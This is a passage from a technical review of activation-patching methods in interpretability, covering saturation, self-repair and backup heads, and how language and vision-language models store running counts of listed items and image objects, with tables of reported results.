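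Heads that detect the repeated name showed the opposite pattern. Restoring them had almost no effect, because the corrupted sentence contained three different names and later heads had no repetition to use, but corrupting them clearly hurt the model's performance. An experimenter who patched in only one direction would have missed either these heads or much of the name mover's importance.

Interactions also depend on how much the two inputs differ. Restoring and corrupting GPT-2 small's heads ranked them almost identically when the sentences differed in a single word (a rank correlation of 0.996), but the correlation fell to 0.509 when all the names changed. Image pairs that differ by one object should therefore give more consistent results than pairs that differ by three, though they make saturation hard to observe.

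In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) classify connections by testing the effects of both corrupting and restoring them. A connection that matters only when corrupted is part of an AND relationship, and one that matters only when restored is part of an OR relationship. If a connection matters in both tests, its contribution adds to the others. They warn that the two tests need comparable thresholds, since otherwise an additive contribution can pass one test and fail the other.

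A negative interaction does not always mean that the model stores duplicates, because an average to which every token contributes can also resemble an OR. In the counting example, the votes have weights of 0.7 for the bar, 0.6 for each square and 1 for the background. Restoring the bar raises the predicted count by 1.24, but corrupting it in the four-object run lowers the count by only 0.60, because the bar then competes with three squares for attention.

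### Copies in unpatched tokens

After a given layer, the vectors at all positions determine everything that follows. Copying the vectors at the bar's three tokens from the source into the target therefore produces exactly the same state as copying the vectors at the other 47 tokens from the target into the source. If restoring the bar fails to produce the source answer, then corrupting the other 47 tokens changes that answer.

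Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, use this equivalence to measure redundancy between image and text. They gave seven models with 7 to 24 billion parameters multiple-choice questions about images, and kept the questions that a model answered correctly with the clean image but not with a blurred, noisy or dark version. They then restored either all the image tokens or all the text tokens after the image, one layer at a time.

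In early layers, only the image tokens could repair the answer, and in late layers only the text tokens could. Between them lay a range of layers in which each group alone repaired more than half of the answers:

| Model | Text tokens repair half from layer | Image tokens repair half until layer |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 8.7 | 10.0 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 12.3 | 14.1 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 14.1 | 17.4 |
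| Gemma 4 12B | 22.0 | 26.4 |

Across the seven models, this range was 1.3 to 4.4 layers wide, with the decimals coming from interpolation between layers. Within it, corrupting one group often has no effect because the other still carries enough information for the answer, as under the OR rule. An experiment that tests only every fourth or fifth layer could miss this range.

Bhutani and colleagues also measured how the information is spread over the image tokens in five of the models. They restored increasingly large sets of tokens, from 1 to 256 and then all of them. In the four models with a separate vision encoder, restoring 12 to 23 tokens inside the encoder recovered half of the full effect when they started with the tokens that a gradient calculation ranked highest. In random order, it took 89 to 200 tokens. The amount recovered by a given number of tokens therefore depends heavily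 on the order of restoration, and little recovery from the first tokens doesn't mean that the remaining ones are irrelevant.

Patching a single position can miss the information entirely. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) copied activations from one image run into another, for example from a picture of a yellow banana into a run on a blue one. In the nine models they patched, copying the last token changed the answer from the visible colour to the usual one in 0–1% of cases, while copying the whole sequence did so in 60–84%. When only the last token was patched, later attention could still draw on the unpatched image tokens, as with the CLS token in the middle layers of the counting model.

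Their results for Qwen2-VL 7B also show an AND-like interaction. Out of 100 images, copying only the image tokens flipped 57 answers and copying only the text tokens flipped none, but copying everything flipped 82. The text tokens appear irrelevant when patched alone, but they contribute when the image tokens change too. In the three largest models, copying the image tokens was as effective as copying everything.

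### Later layers that undo a change

Even when the copied token is the right one, later layers can weaken the change. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven families of language models, each layer's addition partly opposed the one before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 means exactly opposite directions). When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's addition, the next layer adjusted its correction.

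A patch copies the whole residual stream, including additions that the next layer would have partly reversed anyway, so some of the copied vector may be short-lived. The evidence for this reversal comes from text, however, and Patrawala and colleagues cite earlier work that found positive similarity between layers in vision transformers. For vision, Sanghavi's experiment is better evidence, since probes at later layers detected less and less of a patched depth signal.

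A related effect is self-repair, in which later components make up for the loss of an earlier one. In GPT-2 small, removing the three main name movers lowers the logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) attributes this to eight backup heads. Removing these together with the name movers does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual removals. The compensation is often incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which backups replaced about 70% of the lost effect, so removing the original component still had a visible effect.

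A backup head can look like an irrelevant head as long as the main heads work. Gong and colleagues therefore measure each head's effect before and after removing the main heads, and rank heads by the increase. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time. With the best method that used only the intact model, this figure was 67%. An experimenter can likewise measure the effect of corrupting one object token before and after corrupting the others.

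Apparent repair can occur without a backup. Suppose one component adds 4 to the logit difference and a later one always subtracts half of that, for a total of 2. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the total falls by 2 instead of 4. Half of the damage seems to have been repaired, although no component has replaced the first. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that many of the neurons that contributed most to self-repair behaved like this. They reduced the correct answer's score before the removal and reduced it less afterwards.

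Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this is the general explanation. In four language models, they varied the strength of a true-or-false signal in steps instead of removing it. The contributions of most later components changed almost linearly with the signal's strength, whereas a component that switches on only when the signal is lost should have stayed flat and then risen. Lines fitted to three signal strengths predicted the contributions at two others with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91. In GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same pattern.

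These two accounts are partly compatible, because a head's effect can grow after a removal even if it responds in proportion to the signal. The label "backup" also covers different behaviours. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that three heads labelled "backup" had nearly the same effect whether or not the name movers were present, while another head's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were absent. No comparable test exists for the counting model's heads, so self-repair is only a possible cause of that model's saturation.

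Joint removals help distinguish backups from steps in a chain. If two components back each other up, removing both has a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. If both are steps in the same chain, removing one breaks the chain, so removing the other adds little. In a model of gene activity, *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) found that joint effects were about 74% of the sum for pairs of features and 59% for triplets from the same biological pathway. The paper calls this redundancy, but one would expect joint effects smaller than the sum from a chain or from overlapping effects, not from backups.

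### Ceilings and unnatural mixtures

The measure can also create saturation. Suppose the source answer's logit starts 4 below another answer's, and each copied token adds 4 to the difference. If we ignore all other answers, the source answer's probability rises from 2% to 50%, then 98%, then 99.97%. The third token appears to do almost nothing, although it changes the logit difference as much as the first. Rounding has a similar effect. In the first set of weighted votes, predictions of 2.70 and 2.97 both produce an answer of 3.

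Patching can also exaggerate an effect by creating a state that the model never reaches on its own. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) build a small network that distinguishes two classes, A and B. Adding the average difference between the classes to vectors from class B changes the answer to A, as intended. But in one of the two cases, the change comes entirely from a hidden unit that is inactive for every natural input of either class, so the new answer doesn't show how the network normally recognises class A.

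Copying a whole token avoids part of this problem, since the model produced each vector itself, but the combination of vectors is still unnatural. In the four-object experiment, later layers receive three vectors from a four-object image and 47 from an image with a single bar. The model was never trained to give a sensible answer when vectors conflict in this way.

A control of equal size can show whether the content of a change matters. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, removed the output of one block at a time from image classifiers, then compared the damage with what happened when they shuffled the entries of the same change. In DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, the real removal lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 percentage points more than the shuffled change did. In MambaVision-T, which combines attention with another way of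 moving information between tokens, the two changes did almost equal damage on average, so most of the damage came from the size and location of the change.

The same study found strong redundancy between blocks. In the MambaVision models, removing all the blocks of one type did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the single removals added together. Shuffled changes to the same blocks compounded much less, so the blocks' content was responsible for most of the excess.

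### A procedure for measuring saturation

Patching one location at a time leaves more of a mechanism undetermined as the number of locations grows. Kadu and colleagues calculated this for mechanisms described by cubic polynomials with straight-line connections between sites. Single-site patching leaves 30% of the dimensions of that class undetermined with two sites and 71% with five. In practice, effects measured one at a time can still hold when other sites change, but the experimenter has to test this for each mechanism. For one connection in GPT-2 small's name task, changing an earlier head altered a name mover's effect by a median of only 2.6%.

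For the counting model, a fuller experiment could proceed as follows:

1. Choose pairs of images that share some objects but differ in count, such as a bar with three squares and the same bar alone.
2. At every layer, copy subsets of growing size: one object location, then two, three and four. Treat the bar's three tokens as one location, and repeat the experiment with the three tokens separate. Four locations have only 15 non-empty subsets, so it is possible to test them all.
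3. Extend the largest subset to background tokens in several random orders, until it includes all 49 image tokens. Add the CLS token last. The final copy must give the source answer, which checks that the code works.
4. Run every subset in both directions. Corrupting a subset is the same as restoring all the other tokens, so some of these runs may already exist.
5. Add controls with equal counts. For example, use two images that each show four objects but share only the bar. Copying the bar between them should leave the answer at four, and any change measures the damage from mixing two runs. A second control adds a shuffled version of the difference between the two vectors.
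6. Save all ten logits. Besides the top answer, calculate the average of the counts weighted by their probabilities, which shows movement between whole numbers.
7. For each layer and direction, plot the answer against the number of patched tokens, with the controls on the same axes.

The shapes of the curves distinguish the explanations. If each token contributes equally, both the restoring and corrupting curves are straight lines. If any one of several tokens is enough, the restoring curve rises at once and then stays flat, while the corrupting curve stays flat until the last of those tokens is corrupted. If the model needs all of them, the restoring curve stays flat until the last one is restored, while the corrupting curve changes as soon as one is corrupted. If the restoring curve is still below four after all the object locations are restored and reaches four only as background tokens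 are added, the background tokens hold part of the count. If it stays low until the CLS token is added, the count has already been transferred to the CLS token.

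## Running counts in language models

In Huang and Chang's vision transformer, every image token can attend to every other, so several tokens may hold the total count. In a language model with causal attention, earlier items in a list can hold only running counts, while the last item can hold the total.

Running counts are likely even when the task requires only the total, because the model applies the same weights at every position. Suppose a list contains four apples, and a head at the last apple attends equally to all four and a BOS token. The apples then receive 4/5 of its attention. At the second apple, the same head attends equally to the two apples so far and the BOS token, so the apples receive 2/3. A head that can count the whole list therefore also produces a count at every earlier item.

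In this example, each item counts its predecessors directly. In a serial counter, each item would instead add one to the count in the previous item's vector. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) points out that a single counter, updated once per turn, gives the exact answer when letters arrive one at a time. Both mechanisms produce the same running counts, so a probe can't distinguish them. But replacing the vectors of earlier items should produce different results. With direct counting, the next item's count depends on how many items precede it, whereas a serial counter would continue from whatever number the replacement vectors contain.

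### CountScope and the Causal Influence score

Hasani and colleagues gave Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, two open-weight language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, lists of one to nine fruits and asked how many there were. Existing tools for translating a model's vectors into words proved too noisy for numbers, so the researchers built their own, CountScope. To read the fourth apple in a list of six, it works as follows:

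1. Run the model on the list and save the vectors at the fourth apple.
2. Prepare a minimal prompt with one placeholder item and a question about the number of items.
3. Run the model on this prompt, but replace the placeholder's vectors with the saved ones.
4. Record the probability of each number. If the model answers "four", the saved vectors contained a count of four.

CountScope needs no training, because the model itself decodes the number. It shows that a vector can make the model give a certain answer in the minimal prompt, but only a separate test can show whether the model used that vector to answer the original question.

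For those tests, the researchers used their Causal Influence score, which averages the rise in the predicted answer's probability and the fall in the original answer's. If the model originally gives "four" a probability of 1 and the predicted answer is "seven", a patch that moves all of that probability to "seven" scores 1. A patch that moves it all to other answers still scores 0.5. Interpreting a score of 0.5 or less therefore requires checking the predicted answer's probability.

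### Which tokens hold the count

The first experiments put the question after the list. Setting all the list's vectors to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 0.65 on average, while zeroing the question's vectors lowered it by 0.03. (The main text gives 0.73 for the list, but the results for individual counts average 0.65, so the main text probably swaps this figure with the one for vision-language models.) Copying the whole list's vectors from a run with a different count moved the answer to that run's count with a score of 0.61, compared with 0.02 for copying the question's vectors.

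Zeroing only the last item in the list lowered the probability of the correct answer by 0.95, a larger effect than any other item had. The difference between items is stronger evidence of a running count than the drop itself. A model that added one for each item would also be wrong after losing any of them, but each item would have the same effect.

CountScope then showed what individual tokens contain. The table gives the probability of the expected number for Qwen2.5 when the question came first. The expected number is an item's position in the list or, for a comma, the position of the next item.

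| Position | Item, one fruit repeated | Item, all fruits different | Comma after it, all fruits different |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| 8 | 0.84 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The items clearly hold running counts when the list repeats one fruit. If all the fruits differ, the counts become unreliable after about the fifth item, although Hasani and colleagues describe the pattern as only slightly weaker. Qwen2.5 still answered every question about the total number of fruits in these mixed lists correctly, so the commas may supply the count that CountScope does not detect in the items.

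From the second comma onwards, the count that CountScope decodes at each comma is one higher than the number of items before it, perhaps because a comma means that another item will follow. In a list of nine items, CountScope decodes nine at the eighth and last comma, so the last comma can hold the total before the last item appears.

The pattern also appears in prose. In short notes that repeated a word up to five times, CountScope gave the correct position an average probability of 0.81, compared with 0.02 for each wrong number.

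### How much the model depends on separators

To test whether the model uses the commas, Hasani and colleagues replaced the vectors at every comma with those from the first comma. The probability of the correct answer fell by an average of 0.75 for lists that repeated one fruit and 0.97 for mixed lists. For lists that repeated one fruit, the drop was only 0.26 with three items but complete with six. They conclude that the answer follows the commas instead of the items. The drop shows that replacing the comma vectors disrupts counting, but the paper doesn't report which numbers the model gave instead.

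Changing the text itself gave mixed results. With ordinary commas and the question last, Qwen2.5 counted repeated fruits with 92% accuracy. Replacing some commas with random separators lowered its accuracy to 8%, but removing all the separators raised it to 97%. Qwen2.5 can therefore count without commas, though irregular separators disrupt its counting. Llama 3 depends on separators more, since removing them lowered its accuracy from 94% to 19%.

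Larger models are also sensitive to separators. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) measured how far 205 models could count identical items before most of their answers became wrong. One frontier model could count up to 89 copies of the letter "a" when they were separated by commas, but only up to 19 when they were separated by section signs (§). If the model counted abstract items, the choice of separator should make no difference.

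### Continuing from another list's count

Hasani and colleagues' continued-counting experiment tests for a serial counter. They copied the vectors of the last $k$ items of a source list onto the first $k$ items of a target list and let the model compute the remaining items as usual. If the model continues from the copied count, its answer should be

$$\tilde r=N_{\text{source}}+N_{\text{target}}-k$$

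For example, take a source list of five apples, a target list of four, and $k=2$. The first two target items now hold counts of four and five. If the model keeps a running count, the third should hold six and the fourth seven. If it instead computes each item's count directly from the preceding items, it should still answer four.

The results depend strongly on where the question is and how many items the researchers copied:

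| Question | Items copied | Qwen2.5, probability of predicted answer | Qwen2.5, score | Llama 3, probability of predicted answer | Llama 3, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before list | 1 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| Before list | 2 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Before list | 3 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| After list | 1 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| After list | 2 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
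| After list | 3 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.15 |

The evidence is strong when the question comes first and two or three items are copied. Qwen2.5's score of 0.72 for three items understates it, because when the source list has three items, the predicted answer is the same as the target's original answer and the score is zero even if the prediction holds. The predicted answer had an average probability of 1.00, so Qwen2.5 gave it practically every time.

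Copying one item failed. The scores of 0.23 and 0.33 came from a drop in the original answer's probability, while the predicted answer had almost no probability. This counts against the researchers' description of the counter as memoryless, or using only the most recent count. The copy may have failed because it included no comma. With two items, copying both the items and the comma between them gave the predicted answer a probability of 0.82 in Qwen2.5. Copying only the items gave 0.58, and copying only the comma gave 0.23. In Llama 3, copying only the comma gave 0.41, and copying only the items gave 0.17.

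When the question came after the list, the hypothesis mostly failed. The main text gives Qwen2.5's scores as 0.10 to 0.16, which differ from those in the table only by rounding. Scores were low partly because the models gave the target's answer an average probability of only 0.40 to 0.47 before patching, so even a perfect result would have scored about 0.7, but the actual scores were far below that. Llama 3's score of 0.22 for one copied item reflects only damage from patching, because the probability of the predicted answer fell from 0.03 to 0.01.

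Running counts may form even without a request, despite the weak scores. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models to count records scattered through long essays. When they removed the instructions at the start, the average vectors for each running count kept almost exactly the same arrangement. When the question comes last, the models may still form running counts but answer by attending to many items at once. This would also explain why copying the whole list had a strong effect in that setting and copying a few items did not.

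### Independent tests of a transferable counter

Dai and Fan ran a similar experiment on larger open-weight models. From an early layer onwards, they replaced the vectors of the last 8 to 12 items in a sequence with those from a sequence of a different length, then let the sequence continue. If the source sequence has 40 items and five more follow, a transferred count should give 45. The answer matched the prediction exactly in 10 of 13 cases for gpt-oss-20b, 9 of 20 for Gemma 4 26B and 7 of 18 for gpt-oss-120b. Control edits that copied vectors with the same count changed nothing. A transferable count therefore exists in models with up to 120 billion parameters, although the transfer was often inexact.

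A counter can also form in the text a model writes while reasoning. Shan and colleagues studied Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 E4B, which listed the records one by one in their written reasoning. They chose unnumbered lists so the models couldn't read their progress from the text. They copied the vectors of one listed record onto the record before it. In 24 of 30 trials with Qwen and 21 of 30 with Gemma, the model skipped a record and continued from the copied position. When they replaced the vectors with the model's own, this happened in none of the 30 trials with Qwen and two of the 30 with Gemma.

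The copied vectors also identify the record, so the model may have continued after a particular city rather than a particular number. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment doesn't separate these possibilities.

### Separate counters for each type

In a mixed list, the running count seems to track each type of item separately. For "apple, apple, orange, orange, orange, peach, peach, peach, peach", CountScope read a count of two at the last apple, three at the last orange and four at the last peach. Across 500 lists, the count of an item's own type had a much higher probability than the count of all items so far.

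These counters can reset. In a list of two apples, three oranges and then four more apples, the last apple token held a count of four, not six. No apple token holds the total, so the model must combine the two groups to count all the apples. When only one item interrupted a group, the count continued.

On mixed lists with repeated fruits, Llama 3 answered 94% of questions about one type correctly when the question came last, but only 6% of questions about the total. Qwen2.5 answered 88% and 92% correctly, respectively. Separate counters could explain Llama 3's low accuracy on totals, but Qwen2.5 must have some other way to obtain the total.

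### Swapping the last item

If the last item holds the total, copying it from another list should bring that list's count with it. Hasani and colleagues found that this happened when the source list was longer. When it was shorter, the answer tended to be one less than the target's count. They propose that the model reads the largest running count in the list:

$$\tilde r=\max(N_{\text{source}},\,N_{\text{target}}-k)$$

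Swapping a single item between lists shows how this differs from other readouts. When the last item of a seven-item list replaces the last item of a four-item list, the running counts become 1, 2, 3 and 7. The reverse swap gives 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 4.

| Readout | Seven into four | Four into seven |
|---|---|---|
| Last item's count | 7 | 4 |
| Largest running count | 7 | 6 |
| Sum of one mark per item | 4 | 7 |
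| Mean running count, rescaled | 5.5 | 6.1 |

The fourth readout doubles the mean of the running counts and subtracts one, which gives $N$ for an ordinary list of $N$ items because their running counts average $(N+1)/2$. The swap from the longer list rules out the sum and the mean, and the swap from the shorter list rules out the last item's count. Only the largest running count fits both answers that Hasani and colleagues describe.

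An attention head could implement this readout if its scores rose steeply with the running count. In an ordinary list, the head would attend almost entirely to the last item, even without a separate signal that the list has ended.

The scores support the rule unevenly:

| Question | Items copied | Shorter source | Longer source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before list | 1 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Before list | 2 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
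| After list | 1 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| After list | 2 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

Scores were lower with the shorter source, which is the crucial test because the largest count and the last item's count differ there. The commas may again partly explain this, since swapping only the last item leaves the comma before it in place, and according to CountScope that comma already holds the target's full count. The results with the question last give little support for the rule in these models. On images, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL scored at least 0.66 in both settings, and InternVL3.5, another vision-language model, scored between 0.42 and 0.76. But the rule overestimated most of the answers in Huang and Chang's vision transformer, so it isn't a general account of how transformers read counts.

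### Larger counts appear in later layers

Hasani and colleagues also used CountScope to find the layers where the counts form. They copied an item's vectors only up to layer $L$ and let the model compute the remaining layers in the minimal prompt. In the 28-layer Qwen2.5, small counts became readable at about layer 5 and counts near nine at about layer 16.

This pattern fits a serial counter, in which an item can read the previous item's count only after an earlier layer has produced it, so each increment takes at least one layer. Going from one to nine takes eight increments, and the counts emerge over about 11 layers, or about 1.4 layers per increment. Another possible explanation is compression. Hasani and colleagues found that vectors for larger counts lay closer together, so later layers may be needed to separate them.

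They suggest that limited depth explains why language models fail on long lists. If each additional count took 1.4 layers, a 28-layer model would run out of layers at a count of about 17. Dai and Fan's models, many of them much larger, had a median limit of 50 items, and the best reached 627. Those numbers are hard to explain with a strictly serial counter. A model could need fewer layers by working in blocks, for instance by adding four to the count of the item four places back, or by attending to many items at once.

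### Can adding a vector change the count?

If the model stores running counts along a consistent direction, adding the right vector to an item should change its count. Hasani and colleagues averaged the vectors at each list position over several kinds of fruit. To make a third item act like a sixth, they subtracted the average for position three and added the average for position six. They applied this change in layers 21 to 26 and obtained these scores:

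| Shift in position | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.60 |

Vectors from fruit lists also worked on lists of animals, where the model gave the predicted number as its answer 68% of the time on average. The change in count is therefore at least partly independent of the item.

Shan and colleagues tried to repeat this with their scattered records and failed. A regression predicted a record's running count well from the vectors at its last token, with an $R^2$ of 0.91 for Qwen3-8B and 0.83 for Gemma 4 E4B. They then shifted the vectors at the last record by one standard deviation in either direction along a regression direction, one layer at a time. For counts spread evenly from one to ten, a standard deviation is about three counts. They used ten prompts per model, each with three records that the model had counted correctly.

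Gemma's answers never changed. When the researchers pushed Qwen's count upwards, its answer changed seven times, six of them from three to two. Pushing in random directions also lowered some answers, so the changes probably reflect disruption. Ten prompts is a small sample, but if the method had worked as well as it did on the fruit lists, it should have moved more than one answer in the intended direction.

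Several differences between the experiments could explain the disagreement. Shan and colleagues used a regression direction, which can predict a count without controlling it, as Emneby and colleagues showed for birth years. Hasani and colleagues used differences between averages and changed six layers together. The records' counts were also much less distinct. Assigning each record to the nearest average vector gave the correct running count only 46% of the time for Qwen and 40% for Gemma, against 10% for guessing. Shan and colleagues also found that the final token gathers information from many records, so changing the last record may have little effect.

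Dai and Fan's results support this last explanation. In three of six open-weight models, shifting the count at every item position from the middle layers onwards moved the answer by 0.2 to 0.5 for each one-item shift. Random shifts of the same size had little effect, as did shifts along the count direction at the final token of the prompt. In the other three models, the answer didn't move even when the count was shifted at every item, so adding a vector is not a dependable way to control a count.

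### Counting without a running count

A causal model doesn't have to keep a running count, because a token after the list can attend to all the items at once. *InversionView* (Huang, Panwar and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example of this in a small two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer. The model received strings such as "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:" and had to output how many times the character after the bar appeared before the bar, in this case eight. It was correct on 99.53% of test strings.

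To find out what a vector contains, the researchers trained a second model to generate other inputs that produce nearly the same vector. Whatever those inputs have in common is the information in the vector, and whatever varies is information that the vector lacks. This revealed the following steps:

1. In the first layer, the "v" after the bar attends to the earlier copies of "v". Its vector now contains the character and an approximate count, but neighbouring counts are hard to tell apart.
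2. The first feed-forward layer moves the vectors for different counts further apart.
3. In the second layer, the colon attends to the "v" after the bar and copies the count. Most of the information about which character it was disappears.

Huang and colleagues confirmed this path by patching. They changed one character before the bar and copied the resulting activations into the original run. Copying the attention output at the character after the bar accounted for the whole effect on the answer. Also copying the colon's second-layer attention output added almost nothing, because both outputs belong to the same path. The path's first step resembles the CountAttend construction, in which the last token selects all its matches.

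Comparing strings of different lengths showed that the model used position embeddings as a rough estimate of the count, in addition to its exact method. Every string contained three different characters, each occurring one to nine times. A character therefore made up a third of the string on average, and in a string of 27 characters each had to occur nine times. The first test missed this shortcut because a patching experiment with strings of equal length cannot detect it.

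### Counting down to a required length

Some tasks require a model to compare a running count with a target. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for sentences of a given length that end in a given word, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". The model almost always produced the required length up to ten words. At 24 words, its median error was below four words.

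The researchers located the goal by patching between prompts that asked for different lengths. Suppose the source prompt asks for six words and the target prompt for ten, and the model's first five words are the same in both. The researchers would stop the target sentence after five words and copy in vectors from the source prompt. If those vectors contain the goal of six, the model should predict "telescope" as the next word.

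Copying the token "-word", which follows the number in the prompt, began to have this effect at about layer 4. The effect almost disappeared after layer 18, so later tokens must have received the goal from "-word" by then. Three attention heads in layer 18 took substantial information from that token. One was most active early in the sentence, another in the middle and the third at the end, and their combined output grew steadily as the end approached. Dunefsky and colleagues, who call these countdown heads, identified them by the size of their outputs, which is weaker evidence than removing them and checking whether the sentences come out the wrong length.

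The model can also infer the goal. When a prompt contained two random strings of equal length, the model predicted that a third would end after the same number of characters. Dunefsky and colleagues took prompts with strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters and replaced the vectors at the closing delimiters of the first two strings with vectors from strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then predicted that the third string would end near the shorter length. The goal is therefore stored at the end of each string, the first position where a causal model can represent the string's full length.

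Each countdown head compares the length of the finished string, encoded in the key at its closing delimiter, with the position in the new string, encoded in the query at the current token. The keys and queries vary along similar curves. In two of the three heads, a query matched a key most closely when the current position was about equal to the required length. In the third, the match was slightly skewed. Gurnee and colleagues found the same geometry in Claude 3.5 Haiku's line-breaking mechanism, which also divides the range among several heads.

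The outputs of the countdown heads also signalled an approaching end in ordinary text, including DNA sequences, tweets quoted in news articles, the cells of text tables and SHA-256 hashes, which always have 64 characters. This suggests that Llama uses the same mechanism for many kinds of length, although the researchers only observed the heads' activity on these texts and did not intervene.

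## Where the count sits among image tokens

A causal language model reading a list can hold the total only at the last item or after it. A vision-language model (VLM) first runs a bidirectional encoder, which could put the total into the object tokens, the background tokens, a few special tokens, or all of them.

### An encoder that mixes, a decoder that reads in order

An image might have three objects, one in the top left corner, one in the middle and one at the bottom right. The language model, which acts as the decoder, receives the image tokens row by row, and the top left token can't attend to any that follow it. If that token holds a total of three, the total must have come from the encoder. The bottom right token can attend to the whole image, so the decoder can compute the total there even if the encoder left only local information in every token.

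*ResVision* (2026) reports tests of both stages with objects placed in a row. A linear classifier recovered the number of objects from ten encoder tokens with 100% accuracy. It used all ten tokens together and may have added up local signals from the objects, so the result doesn't show that any single token held the total. When the language model counted the objects step by step, its strongest attention moved by roughly one column of tokens per number. With 18 objects spread across only 12 tokens, the strongest attention reached column 10 at the fifteenth step and stayed there.

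### Image tokens and question tokens

Hasani and colleagues ran their counting experiments on images as well as lists. The images showed one to nine coloured shapes on a plain background, and each shape was the size of one cell in the patching experiments. The results below are for Qwen2.5-VL, a VLM with 7 billion parameters, unless stated otherwise.

Setting all the image tokens to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 0.73, while zeroing the question's tokens lowered it by 0.05. The drop from zeroing the image tokens shrank from 0.95 with one object to 0.45 with nine, probably because the model already gave large counts a lower probability. Zeroing these tokens removes the whole image along with the count, so a second test is more informative. When Hasani and colleagues instead copied in the image tokens from a picture with a different number of objects, the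 answer moved to that number with a Causal Influence score of 0.57, compared with 0.03 for copying the question's tokens. The count that determines the answer is therefore mostly in the image tokens.

### Object tokens and background tokens

To find out which image tokens hold the count, the researchers copied either all the object tokens or all the background tokens into CountScope, their minimal counting prompt, and recorded the probability of the correct number. They averaged the results over images with one to five objects, so there were three objects on average:

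| Grid | Average number of object tokens | Average number of background tokens | Probability from object tokens | Probability from background tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 3 | 6 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 6 × 6 | 3 | 33 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| 10 × 10 | 3 | 97 | 0.42 | 0.61 |

Hasani and colleagues conclude that background tokens generally carry a stronger signal about the count than object tokens, except where there is little free space. But the two groups differ greatly in size. In images with three objects on the largest grid, the three object tokens gave a probability of 0.50 and the 97 background tokens gave 0.69, a modest gain for about 32 times as many tokens. Either each background token contains much less information about the count than an object token does, or many of them contain the same information.

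The two columns of probabilities also measure different things. Three object tokens that each contained only the information "there is an object here" could still produce the answer three, because the model could count them again in the new prompt. Background tokens contain no objects, so any count they carry must have reached them through attention. The background result is therefore better evidence that the count has spread beyond the objects. It doesn't show whether the count is in most of the background or in a few tokens. Copying three background tokens at a time and comparing the results with those for three object tokens would help answer that.

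When the researchers copied only four layers of the language model at a time, background tokens gave the stronger signal in early layers, and object tokens became more informative in later layers. This is consistent with the encoder spreading a total over the background and the decoder then building its own count at the objects.

Hasani and colleagues also suggest that a lack of background makes counting harder. As evidence, they report that accuracy was consistently higher with sparse objects than with dense ones, but their table shows this in only nine of twelve comparisons, by about 2 to 9 percentage points, and the reverse in the other three. Even those nine are weak evidence that the model needs background tokens for storage, because crowding also brings the objects closer together.

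### Running counts across an image

The researchers next copied one object at a time, together with the ring of cells around it. The last object in reading order, usually at the lower right, most often carried the total, but copying an earlier object sometimes gave the total a higher probability. In text, the last item clearly held the most information about the total. The encoder probably explains the difference, since it can move information about later objects to earlier tokens.

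The numbers that CountScope read at each object fit a mixture of the two stages. The probability of "five" was 0.76 at the fifth object but almost zero at the first. If the encoder had written the total clearly into every token, "five" would have appeared at the first object too. However, the errors were mostly higher than the object's true position. At the first object, the probability was 0.51 for "one" and 0.41 for "two", and at the fourth, "five" was more likely than "four" (0.49 against 0.34). A strictly causal count cannot include the next object, so the encoder may have added some information about what follows.

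In photographs of everyday scenes, the pattern was similar but weaker. The number matching an object's place in the order had an average probability of 0.38, compared with 0.15 for each of the other numbers. Objects were ordered from left to right and top to bottom, the same order as the image tokens.

The models could also continue a count copied from one image into another, although less reliably than in the best text experiments. When the researchers copied two objects and placed the question after the image, the predicted answers had an average probability of 0.49 in Qwen2.5-VL and 0.56 in InternVL3.5. The text model Qwen2.5 had reached only 0.10 with the question in the same place. With one copied object, the averages for the two vision-language models fell to 0.24 and 0.36. The unpatched image tokens may still have carried the target image's total from the encoder, which would weaken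 the effect of the copied count.

### Dividing the image with lines

If the decoder can count only a few objects reliably, it may do better when the image is divided into smaller groups. Hasani and colleagues drew lines that split images of 10 to 20 objects into four rows and asked for the total:

| Image | Written reasoning | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No lines | No | 10.0% |
| No lines | Yes | 15.3% |
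| Lines | No | 50.4% |

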